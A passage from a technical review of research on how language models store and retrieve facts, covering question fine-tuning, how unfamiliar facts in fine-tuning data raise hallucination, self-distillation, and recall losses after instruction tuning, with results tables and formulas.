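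To locate the failure, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to read an answer from the model's activations on a question, and then used the same probe on the matching biography. They calculated the share of stored facts that the model failed to retrieve:

failure ratio = (A_biography − A_question) / A_biography

A is the probe's accuracy on each kind of text. If the probe finds 90% of the answers in the biographies and 30% in the questions, the model has failed to retrieve two thirds of what it stored. This ratio was high when the model was trained on the biographies before the questions, and low when it was trained on both together.

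Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar the model's activations were for a biography and a question about the same fact. For people's jobs, 76% of cases passed a similarity threshold after mixed training, compared with 20% when the biographies came first. Retrieval mostly succeeded above the threshold and failed below it. However, the researchers chose which directions in the activations to compare partly by how well those directions separated successes from failures, so the clean split at the threshold is weaker evidence than it appears. The failure ratio doesn't depend on that choice. Their explanation is that mixed training pushes the model to represent a fact the same way whether it is reading a biography or a question. Training in two stages does little to bring the two representations together.

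Mixed training also limits what we can infer from a right answer. Suppose a base model has read thousands of quiz pages about actors, and after fine-tuning it correctly answers a question about an actor who was on none of them. It learned the fact in pretraining, but it may be able to state the fact only because it read quizzes about other actors. So the right answer is weak evidence that the model can state facts from a field in which it has read documents but few questions. With real pretraining data, it is also hard to rule out that the model saw the test question in different words.

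### Teaching questions before documents

In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether the order of training matters in full-sized models. They trained Llama 2 further on Wikipedia articles about 2023, most of which contained facts new to it. The test questions were about 256 film articles, and another 1,720 film articles were available with questions for training. The table shows the share of test questions answered exactly.

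| Training | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| Test articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All articles, then the training questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| All articles and training questions mixed | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Training articles with their questions, then the test articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

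After the usual training order, documents first and questions second, the smaller model answered less than half as many questions as it could when given the article. It had nevertheless memorised the test articles well enough to predict their tokens with near certainty. Training on questions before the test articles raised the score by 15 to 16 points. Adding a first stage of training on questions alone raised the smaller model's score to 48.1%.

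Forgetting does not explain the weak result of the usual order, because the score stayed at 30.2% when Jiang and colleagues kept the test articles in the training data during the question stage. The smaller model later scored 38.2% on the test articles when it saw each training article's questions just before the article, in blocks of three repetitions, but 27.2% when the questions came just after. The researchers conclude that a model absorbs a document better once it has learned how people will ask about its contents. The practice needs repetition, though, since a single round of training articles and questions gave only 33.3%.

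Some of the benefit carried over to other subjects. After training on articles and questions from other fields, the smaller model scored 36.9% on questions about the films, compared with 23.6% with the usual training order. The same kind of training helped it with Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, where it scored 58.1%, compared with 29.6% for a model trained on the biographies without this preparation.

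The two teams interpret the 30.3% differently. Jiang and colleagues say it departs from the earlier finding, because training on questions after documents did help a little. They suggest that Llama 2 had already learned how to extract facts because its pretraining data mixed documents and questions. Allen-Zhu and Li cite the same study as confirming their results in a pretrained model. Both readings have some support, since a pretrained model can answer some questions about new documents without special practice, but far fewer than its memory of the text would suggest.

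### Facts that one wording was enough to teach

The strongest challenge to the original result comes from Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on one biography for each of 1,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of them. It correctly answered 89.6% of questions about the other half, even though the questions came in five different wordings. With three paraphrased biographies per person, it scored 94.2%. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2 scored 52.8% with one biography and 54.5% with three. Adding paraphrased biographies therefore made little difference to either model's score after fine-tuning.

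In this experiment, QA fine-tuning was also a much better test of stored facts than prompting. After learning from single biographies, Qwen 2 answered 7.1% of the questions with one solved example in the prompt. After fine-tuning on questions about other people, it answered 52.8%.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found a large loss when questions came second. Their data covered ten times as many people, and their models and training settings were also different. We can't tell which difference matters most. A pretrained model has already been trained on varied text about many real people, which may help it as the celebrities helped Allen-Zhu and Li's model. That would explain the high scores that Zhu and colleagues report, but not the disagreement, since both studies used pretrained models.

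A model that has memorised a fact in only one wording can still learn to answer questions about it. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) made a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters memorise invented facts, each written as a name, a meaningless symbol that stood for a relation such as "mother", and the answer. After 20 rounds, the model answered ordinary prompts about these facts with 36% accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 50 facts per relation, using one ordinary wording, and it reached 76% on facts left out of the fine-tuning. More repetition during memorisation improved the results. In a test on who wrote which books, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new wordings was 35% after three rounds of memorisation and 98% after 20.

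This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation better than it might seem. In the bare form, no birth date or university comes between the name and the answer, so the model has little to rely on except the name and the symbol. Fine-tuning then only has to teach it that the symbol means "mother". When Wu and colleagues removed the symbol and had the model memorise pairs of names and answers, fine-tuning no longer carried over to other facts. Whether it carries over seems to depend on whether the clues the model learned to use are also in the question, or can be linked to something in it.

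### From invented biographies to real text

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied how a model's memory of facts develops during pretraining. The researchers trained a 44-million-parameter model on invented biographies whose wording and order changed every time. Fine-tuning the model on questions at each stage would have taken too much computing, so they measured how well it predicted attributes in new sentences. Each sentence gave the person's name and indicated the type of attribute before the answer. If majors are drawn evenly from 100 options, a model that knows nothing about individuals can at best give each option a probability of 1/100. Its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer) is then ln 100, or about 4.6. A lower loss on new wordings shows that the model has learned something about particular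 people.

The model quickly learned which answers were common, then stopped improving for a long time before it began to learn facts about individuals. This plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. During it, the model was learning to direct its attention from the attribute back to the name. Attention is the mechanism that carries information between positions in a text. Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by restarting training with attention patterns copied from a model that had passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared more often than others, which may partly explain why celebrities helped. Varying the sentence order was crucial, and some variety in wording was also necessary.

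Allen-Zhu and Li expect such findings to apply to large models mainly because the mechanism looks the same. Earlier studies of large pretrained models found that information about a person appears in the activations at the end of the person's name, as it does in small models trained on varied biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li also report similar results in follow-up work with models of 1 billion parameters and 20 million invented people. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) also reports, in a different artificial setting, that pretraining alone is insufficient and that fine-tuning on some subjects carries over to others.

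The text is the weaker part of the analogy. *FictionalQA* (2025), which offers more natural invented documents, calls the biographies "quite templatic". Their facts are also unrelated to one another, while real facts often support each other. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) compared ways of teaching pretrained models more complex material and found that, for the same amount of text, presenting the same knowledge from different angles worked better than paraphrasing it. Allen-Zhu and Li's advice that small models are good enough to reword training text may not hold in general. According to *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), documents rewritten by a 1-billion-parameter model were of no real use.

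The 9.7% is therefore not an estimate of how much a real base model can express after fine-tuning. Lincoln's birthplace appears in thousands of texts, in many different wordings, and a model that has memorised it can very probably state it. A model is more likely to memorise a fact without being able to state it if the fact appears in only a few documents with nearly the same wording, such as copies of a press release. An evaluator who has the source document can check for this by giving the model the text that leads up to the fact, provided that text doesn't give the answer away. If the model completes the original sentence but fails the question, it has probably memorised the passage without connecting the fact to the subject's name.

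## How unfamiliar facts in the fine-tuning data lower the score

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the pretraining data included a biography of every person in the fine-tuning questions. Real fine-tuning data rarely match a model's knowledge this closely, because people or other models write the example answers, and some contain facts that the base model never learned. Training on such facts can make the model give wrong answers to other questions that it could answer before. Two testers who fine-tune the same base model on different questions can therefore get very different scores.

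### Sorting facts by what the base model can answer

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured this effect in PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. Gekhman was also the lead author of *Inside-Out*, which came out a year later. The questions come from EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions such as "Where was X born?" generated from database entries.

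The researchers first tested which answers the model already knew. They asked it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples of the same kind of question. For each prompt, they recorded the greedy answer, formed by choosing the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort each fact into one of four categories.

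| Category | Ten greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All right | Any result | 23.5% |
| Maybe known | Some right | Any result | 25.8% |
| Weakly known | None right | At least one right | 17.7% |
| Unknown | None right | None right | 33.0% |

A fact could end up in the unknown category by mistake if the model gives it a very low probability. This seems to have been rare, because no fine-tuned version of the model answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly. The weakly known category is less reliable, since a single right answer in 160 attempts may be a guess.

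Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions each, with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on 10,481 other questions. No subject or answer appeared in both training and test. They trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point the model answered every training question correctly. They also recorded the score at the epoch where accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 epochs. Ending training at that peak is called early stopping.

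### One base model, scores from 43.6% to 25.8%

In one series of runs, each training set contained facts from a single category. A further set had the natural mix of all four.

| Facts in the training set | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 epochs | Highly known facts, early stop | Highly known facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
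| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

The same base model scored between 25.8% and 43.6%, depending on which questions it was fine-tuned on and when training stopped. Nearly all of that difference comes from facts the base model could already state. When each category is weighted by its share of the test, "highly known" facts account for about 10 of the 17.8 points lost and "maybe known" facts for almost 9, slightly offset by a gain of less than a point on unknown facts. Before fine-tuning, the model's greedy answers to the highly known questions were right with all ten prompts, but after 50 epochs on unknown facts, it got 44% of those questions wrong.

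The model scored highest overall when it was trained on maybe known facts rather than highly known ones. After early stopping, it answered 69.9% of the maybe known test questions correctly if it had trained on maybe known facts, but only 60.1% if it had trained on highly known ones. Training on facts that it knew less reliably seems to have helped it state others like them. Even the best overall score, 43.6%, is well below the 67% of test questions that the base model had answered correctly at least once, although lucky guesses inflate the 67%.

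Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, also found that scores on closed-book questions depend on the training set. Models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than those fine-tuned on 240, and performance varied by more than 12% depending on how well the model already knew the training facts. Up to 90% of the changes to the weights did not improve the model's knowledge, and undoing them could raise the score. We can't infer from this whether fine-tuning had hidden the missing facts or erased them, because restoring the original weights would fix either problem.

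### Why stopping early prevents most of the harm

A model learns unknown facts much more slowly than it learns to give answers it already knows. When half the training facts were unknown, Gekhman and colleagues found that at the early stopping point the model had fitted most of the known facts but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. To fit a fact here means to answer its training question correctly. They summarised the relation between fitting and test accuracy, in percentage points, with a linear regression:

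accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (fitted known facts / all training facts) − 8.3 × (fitted unknown facts / all training facts)

In the set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, if the model has fitted 90% of the known facts and 10% of the unknown ones at the early stopping point, these make up 0.45 and 0.05 of the whole set. The predicted accuracy is then 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4 = 39.8%. After 50 epochs the model has fitted everything, so both shares are 0.5 and the prediction is 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4%. The measured scores were 43.0% and 38.8%. Both predictions are two or three points too low, but the formula predicts most of the fall.

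A regression can't show that the unknown facts cause the fall, because the model fits more of them the longer it trains, and long training might do harm by itself. Gekhman and colleagues checked this by deleting the unknown facts from each set and training again. The early-stopped scores hardly changed. After 50 epochs, however, the models trained without unknown facts did much better than those trained with them, and scored close to their early-stopped results, so long training did little harm when the data contained no unknown facts.

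Unfamiliar facts also lowered the score on kinds of question that were not in the training data. On seven such kinds, the score fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the kinds used in training, and the two coefficients were 3.2 and −3.0. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are located made the model worse at saying who founded a company. These results come from a single base model, and the researchers did not test whether the model still stored the facts it now got wrong.

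### Known facts left out of the training

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with other models and measured the drop in score more directly. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on held-out highly known facts.

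Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained on the known facts alone, accuracy stayed high and ended at 95.8%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters ended at 85 to 86% with the unknown facts and 95 to 97% without them.

Accuracy fell more on less secure facts. In the small model, it dropped from about 64% to 43% on held-out maybe known facts. But accuracy on weakly known facts was lower after training on highly known facts alone (4 to 5%) than after training on the mixture (about 14%). A tester who fine-tunes only on well-known facts will thus preserve accuracy on the facts the model knows best but miss some of those it can barely recall.

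Kaplan and colleagues also froze parts of the network during training. These models alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately and seem to hold much of the factual knowledge.

| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward weights only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
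| Attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All weights, known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |

Attention-only training protected the held-out facts because the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts. Whichever weights the researchers trained, the model generally lost more of the held-out facts as it learned more new ones. In the two larger models, training all the attention weights did not prevent this loss, so the researchers had to train only one type of attention matrix.

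Self-distillation lets the model learn the new facts while losing few of the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts and kept a frozen copy of it as a "teacher". They then trained on all the facts with an extra penalty:

loss = prediction loss + λ × KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ model's probabilities)

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still learn that an unfamiliar town is in Greece, but the penalty increases if its predictions change more widely. With this penalty, accuracy on held-out facts ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15. Methods that restrict how the weights can change did much worse, with final accuracy between 78% and 84%.

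The penalty works by preserving the teacher's ranking of the most likely answers. In a test with 10,000 invented places, applying it only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position reduced the drop in score from about 10 points to 3, while applying it to 76 random tokens made no difference.

The effect was smaller in ordinary instruction tuning. Kaplan and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of varied requests and answers, and tested it on 229 well-known facts. Accuracy rose from the base model's 82.1% to 86.9% after three epochs, then fell to 79.5% after five, only six questions below the base model. Runs with self-distillation and attention-only training ended at 85.2% and 86.0%, both above the base model. So a short run of ordinary instruction tuning may help a model state more of the facts it knows, even when the data contain some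 unfamiliar ones.

### Guessing, crowding or interference

Researchers have proposed three explanations for the loss. The first is that the model copies a way of answering. If the training data require an answer to every question, even those the model has no knowledge about, it may learn to give plausible answers without using the knowledge it has. The second is that the network has limited capacity, so new facts replace old ones. The third is interference, in which learning a fact about one subject changes the model's answers about similar subjects because they depend on the same weights.

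*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) supports the copying explanation. A model's wrong answers to questions outside its knowledge resemble the answers given to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues also favoured this explanation, because the harm spread to unrelated kinds of question. When they replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", longer training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model still answered. But this also removed all the new facts, so the result also fits the interference explanation. Copying guesses on unfamiliar questions also doesn't explain why the model loses answers it already knew.

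To separate the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one a real country at random. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers trained the model on between 1,000 and 1 million of these facts, and it learned them all. Training on a million facts about places with name-like names reduced accuracy on real, held-out places by 39 points, while training on random identifiers never reduced it by more than about 4 points.

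This is strong evidence against a simple capacity limit, since the model stored a million new facts about identifiers and lost almost nothing. It also rules out a general habit of guessing, which the model should have learned equally well from both kinds of place. But the model could still have learned a narrower habit of guessing whenever a question contains something that looks like a place name, which the identifiers would not trigger.

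The loss also depended on how similar the new names were to real ones. Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two tokens of each invented name with tokens of the kind found in the identifiers, and trained on 10,000 facts of each type. They measured similarity to real cities from the base model's activations before fine-tuning.

| Invented subject | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
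|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name made from real pieces | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

They explain this with a simplified model of memory. Each subject x has a vector kₓ, called its key, each answer y has a vector u_y, and a matrix W links them. The score of an answer is u_yᵀWkₓ, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. A training step on a new fact changes W, and the effect on an old subject's scores is

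change in score of y = η × (effect on answer y) × (k_new · k_old)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Suppose the keys have length one and a step raises the score of "Greece" by 1 for Bergadena. If Milan's key overlaps with Bergadena's by 0.7, the score of "Greece" for Milan rises by 0.7. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy once the score of some other country overtakes Italy's. A single step rarely does this, but the effects of thousands of facts can add up. Facts whose right answer has only a small lead are lost first, which fits the heavier losses among maybe known facts.

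The simplified model predicts which names will be most harmful, but not how much harm they will do. The identifiers did almost no harm, even though their similarity was 0.45, far from zero. Still, interference fits these experiments better than the other two explanations. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the internal representations of held-out places moved about twice as far when the language model learned name-like places as when it learned identifiers.

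### Facts the model has read but barely knows

Training facts can lower the score even when they aren't new to the model. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) compared training on well-known and little-known facts. The answers in both sets of training questions were "USA", "soccer" or "actor", but one set was about popular subjects, such as which country Chrysler is in, and the other was about obscure ones. The test questions had different answers, so repeating an answer from training would not help.

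The base model answered 20.1% of the test questions correctly without examples. It answered 44.5% correctly after fine-tuning on well-known facts and 37.4% after fine-tuning on little-known ones. Both training sets gave the model better access to its knowledge, but an evaluator who used the little-known facts would have measured 7 points less of it. The gap between the two was widest for less popular test facts. On history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored 61.4% after training on the half of the data most familiar to it, 55.6% after training on the other half and 58.8% after training on all the data.

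In an artificial version of the experiment, Ghosal and colleagues made sure that the model had seen every fact in pretraining and could complete it in its original form. Fine-tuning on the least popular facts still gave a result about 10% worse than fine-tuning on the most popular. Dividing facts into known and unknown is therefore partly a simplification, because the effect depends on how firmly the model has stored each fact.

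Ghosal and colleagues explain the lower score as the result of a shortcut. When asked for an obscure person's occupation, a model can either use what it has stored about the name or give a common occupation such as "actor". Each training step makes it rely more on whichever part of the question better predicts the answer, which is the name for a well-stored fact and the word "occupation" for a poorly stored one. Since that word appears in every question about occupations, training on poorly stored facts also affects answers about people who were not in the training data. In the one-layer network that they analysed mathematically, shifting attention away from the name can suppress facts without erasing them. They also found that Llama's attention to names fell after training on obscure facts.

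Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, saw the same drop in attention to names when models learned new facts about invented people. Penalising changes in the output of the attention layers reduced the harm, which suggests these changes are part of the cause. But Kaplan and colleagues got the full 15-point loss with the attention weights frozen, so the loss can't depend on changes to those weights. Attention patterns can still shift when the weights are frozen, because the feed-forward layers change what the attention layers receive.

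The two teams also emphasise different kinds of similarity. Dang and colleagues trained a model on reasoning questions about unknown facts and tested it on variants of those questions.

| Test question compared with training | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Similar wording, same meaning | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 5.9% |

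They conclude that the harm spreads through shared wording and hardly at all through shared meaning. Kaplan and colleagues kept the wording fixed and varied the names, so the two results don't conflict. New facts probably affect both similarly worded questions and subjects that the model represents similarly.

The effect of unknown facts also depends on their distribution and their order in training. Dang and colleagues found that even a small number seriously harmed accuracy when they made up all the training facts of one type, such as people's universities. Including some known facts of the same type reduced the harm. When they trained on unknown facts first and put known ones in the last fifth of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same data gave a worse result. The known facts at the end were about people who weren't in the test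 questions, so they could not have taught the model the test answers. The model must still have known those answers after training on the unknown facts.

Mixing in known facts doesn't always solve the problem. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to teach an instruction-tuned Llama model up to 3,000 unknown facts. The model lost the fewest known answers when the training data also included known facts, but its scores on outside benchmarks still fell. With ten known facts for each of the 3,000 new ones, it learned only 48% of the new facts, compared with 98% when trained without the known facts. It may have kept more known answers partly because it learned less. When a few answers dominated the training data, the model also tended to give those answers to other questions, as it would if it had learned a shortcut.

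### Removing unfamiliar claims from instruction data

These experiments mostly use short questions, but a typical instruction-tuning example is a long answer that mixes familiar and unfamiliar claims. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, study what they call knowledge-aligned fine-tuning, which limits the training answers to what the base model knows. Their own method, Recall Rewrite, works as follows:

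1. Another language model splits each training answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual claim.
2. The base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it.
3. The other language model rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

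For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3, about 79% of the factual claims in 3,468 training answers passed this test. Becker and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia. Rewriting the training answers raised the share of supported claims from 36.0% to 56.2%, mainly because the model said less. The number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, and refusals rose from 4 to 252.

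To isolate the effect of unknown claims, they varied the share of known claims in the training answers while keeping the number of refusals in the training data fixed.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Supported share in biographies | Supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

Unfamiliar claims in training clearly made the biographies less accurate. But the model trained on half-unknown data would rank first by number of true statements, because it attempted nearly every biography. Accuracy hardly changed between 50% and 0% known, so the table doesn't show the steady decline that Gekhman and colleagues found. The training answers also became shorter as the known share fell, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of adding more unfamiliar claims.

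### False statements learned from the model's own reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model can be trained on unfamiliar and even false claims that it wrote itself. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studied six models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so if a model reasons that Mount Everest is in Arizona, then corrects itself and names the right mountain, training makes the whole text more likely, including the false statement. In the six models, 27 to 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false claim.

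Atmakuru and Goyal turned these false claims into multiple-choice questions and tested how often the models picked the claims before and after the training step that rewarded them. The rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, but by only 0.17 points for false claims the models had made about questions left out of training. The models learned claims they had immediately taken back just as well as the others. When "none of the above" was the right option, they chose it 7.23 points less often after training.

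A KL penalty reduced the average increase by only about half a point. The penalty had a weight of 0.001 here and 1 in the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, so this result is hard to compare with the success of self-distillation and may not contradict it.

After this kind of training, a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that pretraining left a gap, because post-training may have strengthened that answer. The size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain, since a model that picks a false claim from a list won't necessarily state it unprompted. However, the probability that the models assigned to the false claims as free text rose sharply after the rewarded step and stayed higher. Atmakuru and Goyal did not measure whether the models also lost true facts.

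## Factual recall before and after instruction tuning

In the experiments in the last section, researchers chose the fine-tuning data. The models people use go through much longer post-training, mostly on data that developers keep private. But some developers release both the base model and the instruction-tuned version, so anyone can test both on the same questions.

In 2022, OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-3 to follow instructions and found that the resulting model, InstructGPT, did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests. They called this loss the alignment tax. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, describe it as a failure to solve problems that the base version could solve. In OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023), the model's average score on a set of exams was nearly the same before and after post-training, which made the tax look small. But an average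 can stay the same while many answers change, and exams test reasoning and reading as well as memory.

### Recall from a bare list of examples

Comparisons of plain factual recall have more often found a loss after instruction tuning. When Wu, Khan and colleagues used prompts with many examples, nearly all of the 14 instruction-tuned models scored lower than their base versions.

They also compared which facts the two versions knew, using a subsumption rate:

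η = (facts that both versions know) / (facts that the tuned version knows)

If the tuned model knows 60 facts and the base model knows 57 of those, η is 0.95. The measured values of η were high, so instruction tuning had added few facts that the base model could not already recall, and these did little to offset the facts lost.

However, a bare list of pairs may put tuned models at a disadvantage. Continuing a list is very close to what a base model does in pretraining, while instruction tuning trains the model to respond to requests. A tuned model that has become worse at inferring the pattern would score lower without having lost any facts. To rule this out, we would also need to test the tuned model with questions phrased as requests.

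### The areas of lakes

Khalil and Mourad needed a model with good recall because their competition banned fine-tuning and search and limited models to 32 billion parameters. To compare candidates, they asked each model for 100 areas, such as those of lakes. They worded each question several ways, sampled 8 to 12 answers, and took the most frequent one, which they counted as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure.

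The base models received an unfinished sentence to complete. The tuned models received the same kind of prompt and were also tested through the chat format. The last column shows how often at least one sample contained the right answer.

| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, completion | Tuned, chat | Right at least once, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 88% | 58% | 59% | 95% → 69% |
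| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 72% | 32% | 37% | 84% → 47% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 72% | 64% | 64% | 82% → 77% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 66% | 63% | 90% → 87% |

The two tuned Gemma 3 models scored 29 and 35 points lower in chat format than their base models did in completion format, and the other two tuned models scored 8 points lower each. An unsuitable prompt is unlikely to explain the large losses, because the tuned models did about equally badly in both formats. Khalil and Mourad also tested four other tuned models, and the scores in the two formats differed by at most 5 points for each of the eight.

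These results show how testing tuned models can mislead someone who wants to compare base models. Among the tuned 27-billion-parameter models, Gemma 2 scores 64% in the chat format and Gemma 3 scores 59%, but among the base models Gemma 3 is ahead by 16 points.

With only 100 items, the smaller losses are uncertain. If we treat the two scores in a pair as independent, a gap of 8 points has a standard error of about 6.6 points, so it could easily be chance. The true standard error is probably somewhat smaller, because both versions answered the same questions. Khalil and Mourad also tested seating capacities, and all four base models did at least as well as their tuned versions on both kinds of fact, which makes a small real loss more likely. The gaps of around 30 points are much too large to be chance.

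Khalil and Mourad reported each model's results with its best wording, which they chose using the same 100 items they scored. As they note, this makes the figures a little too high, especially for models whose results vary widely with wording. It can't account for the 30-point gap, because a gap also appears on new items. On 100 different areas in the competition's test set, their system scored 0.820 with the base version of the larger Gemma 3, while their best chat system scored 0.617 with the tuned version.

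Areas are also an unusual kind of fact to test, because the model must produce a number without options to choose from, and near misses count as wrong. An answer of 65,000 square kilometres for Lake Victoria would fail, since the reference figure is 68,800. A slight loss of precision in what the model has stored could therefore lower the score a lot.

### From 30 points to less than 9

The competition covered six kinds of fact, and on the whole test the base Gemma 3 scored 0.684 and the tuned version 0.568. The difference in weights is not the only cause of this 0.116 gap, because Khalil and Mourad also used different methods to get answers from each model. They drew 64 to 256 completions per item from the base model and kept the answers that recurred. They gave the tuned model a detailed chat prompt with solved examples, asked it to check each candidate answer, and fitted a formula to combine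 these signals.

They also ran the completion system on both versions of each model, so only the weights differed. The tuned weights lowered the score by 0.085 for each of the two Gemma 3 models and by 0.016 for Mistral Nemo, and did not lower it for Gemma 2. So for the larger Gemma 3, about three quarters of the gap came from the weights, and the remaining 0.031 came from the chat format and the rest of the system.

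The loss varied with the kind of fact, so it was much smaller on the whole test than on areas. Between the base completion system and the tuned chat system, the score fell by 20 points on areas and 16 on seating capacities. It fell by about 9 on stock exchange listings and on cities of death, 7 on award winners (with only ten items) and 1 on neighbouring countries. Many texts mention which countries border each other, but few give the area of a minor lake. Instruction tuning may therefore do more harm to facts that the base model has stored weakly, as fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts did in the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues. But the numeric questions are also marked most strictly, so these results can't separate the effect of weak storage from that of strict marking.

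### Ten samples can't show that a fact is gone

Khalil and Mourad conclude from the last column of the table that the tuned Gemma 3 forgot facts it had learned. The larger Gemma 3 model gave the right answer at least once for 95% of the items before tuning but only 69% after, whereas this share barely fell for Gemma 2 and Mistral Nemo. Khalil and Mourad infer that a model with heavy losses can no longer produce some of the right answers, while a model with light losses still can but chooses badly among the answers it can produce.

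Ten samples are too few to show that the model has lost the fact. If it still gives the right area with a probability of 5% on each try, ten tries will miss it 60% of the time. Because the area could be anything from a few square kilometres to tens of thousands, a 5% probability for the right number would mean that the model has kept much of what it learned. An answer's absence from ten samples shows that it has become unlikely, which would also happen if tuning had suppressed the fact.

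Tuning can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Zhang, Cao and colleagues found that entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, kept falling during instruction tuning. A model that puts most of its probability on one answer will repeat it in most of the ten samples, so a correct answer ranked second is less likely to appear. Khalil and Mourad saw a similar effect when they set temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, very low and got 64 nearly identical samples. The fall from 95% to 69% is good evidence that the model expresses less of its knowledge, but it doesn't measure how much the model still stores.

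### Counting losses and gains separately

To find the changes that an average hides, Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models question by question, on about 100 tests and subtests. They define two quantities:

F = (questions right before and wrong after) / (all questions)

B = (questions wrong before and right after) / (all questions)

The change in accuracy is B − F.

Some of these changes come from guessing. The correction again assumes that a model guesses evenly among the k options whenever it doesn't know the answer, so that lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of its answers at an accuracy of a. To estimate how many questions go from right to wrong by chance, they multiply the share of lucky guesses before training by the share of wrong answers after it:

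F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

The correction subtracts this product from F and sets any negative result to zero. The estimate for B is the same product, so the correction lowers losses and gains by the same amount without changing the difference between them.

### Checking the correction by hand

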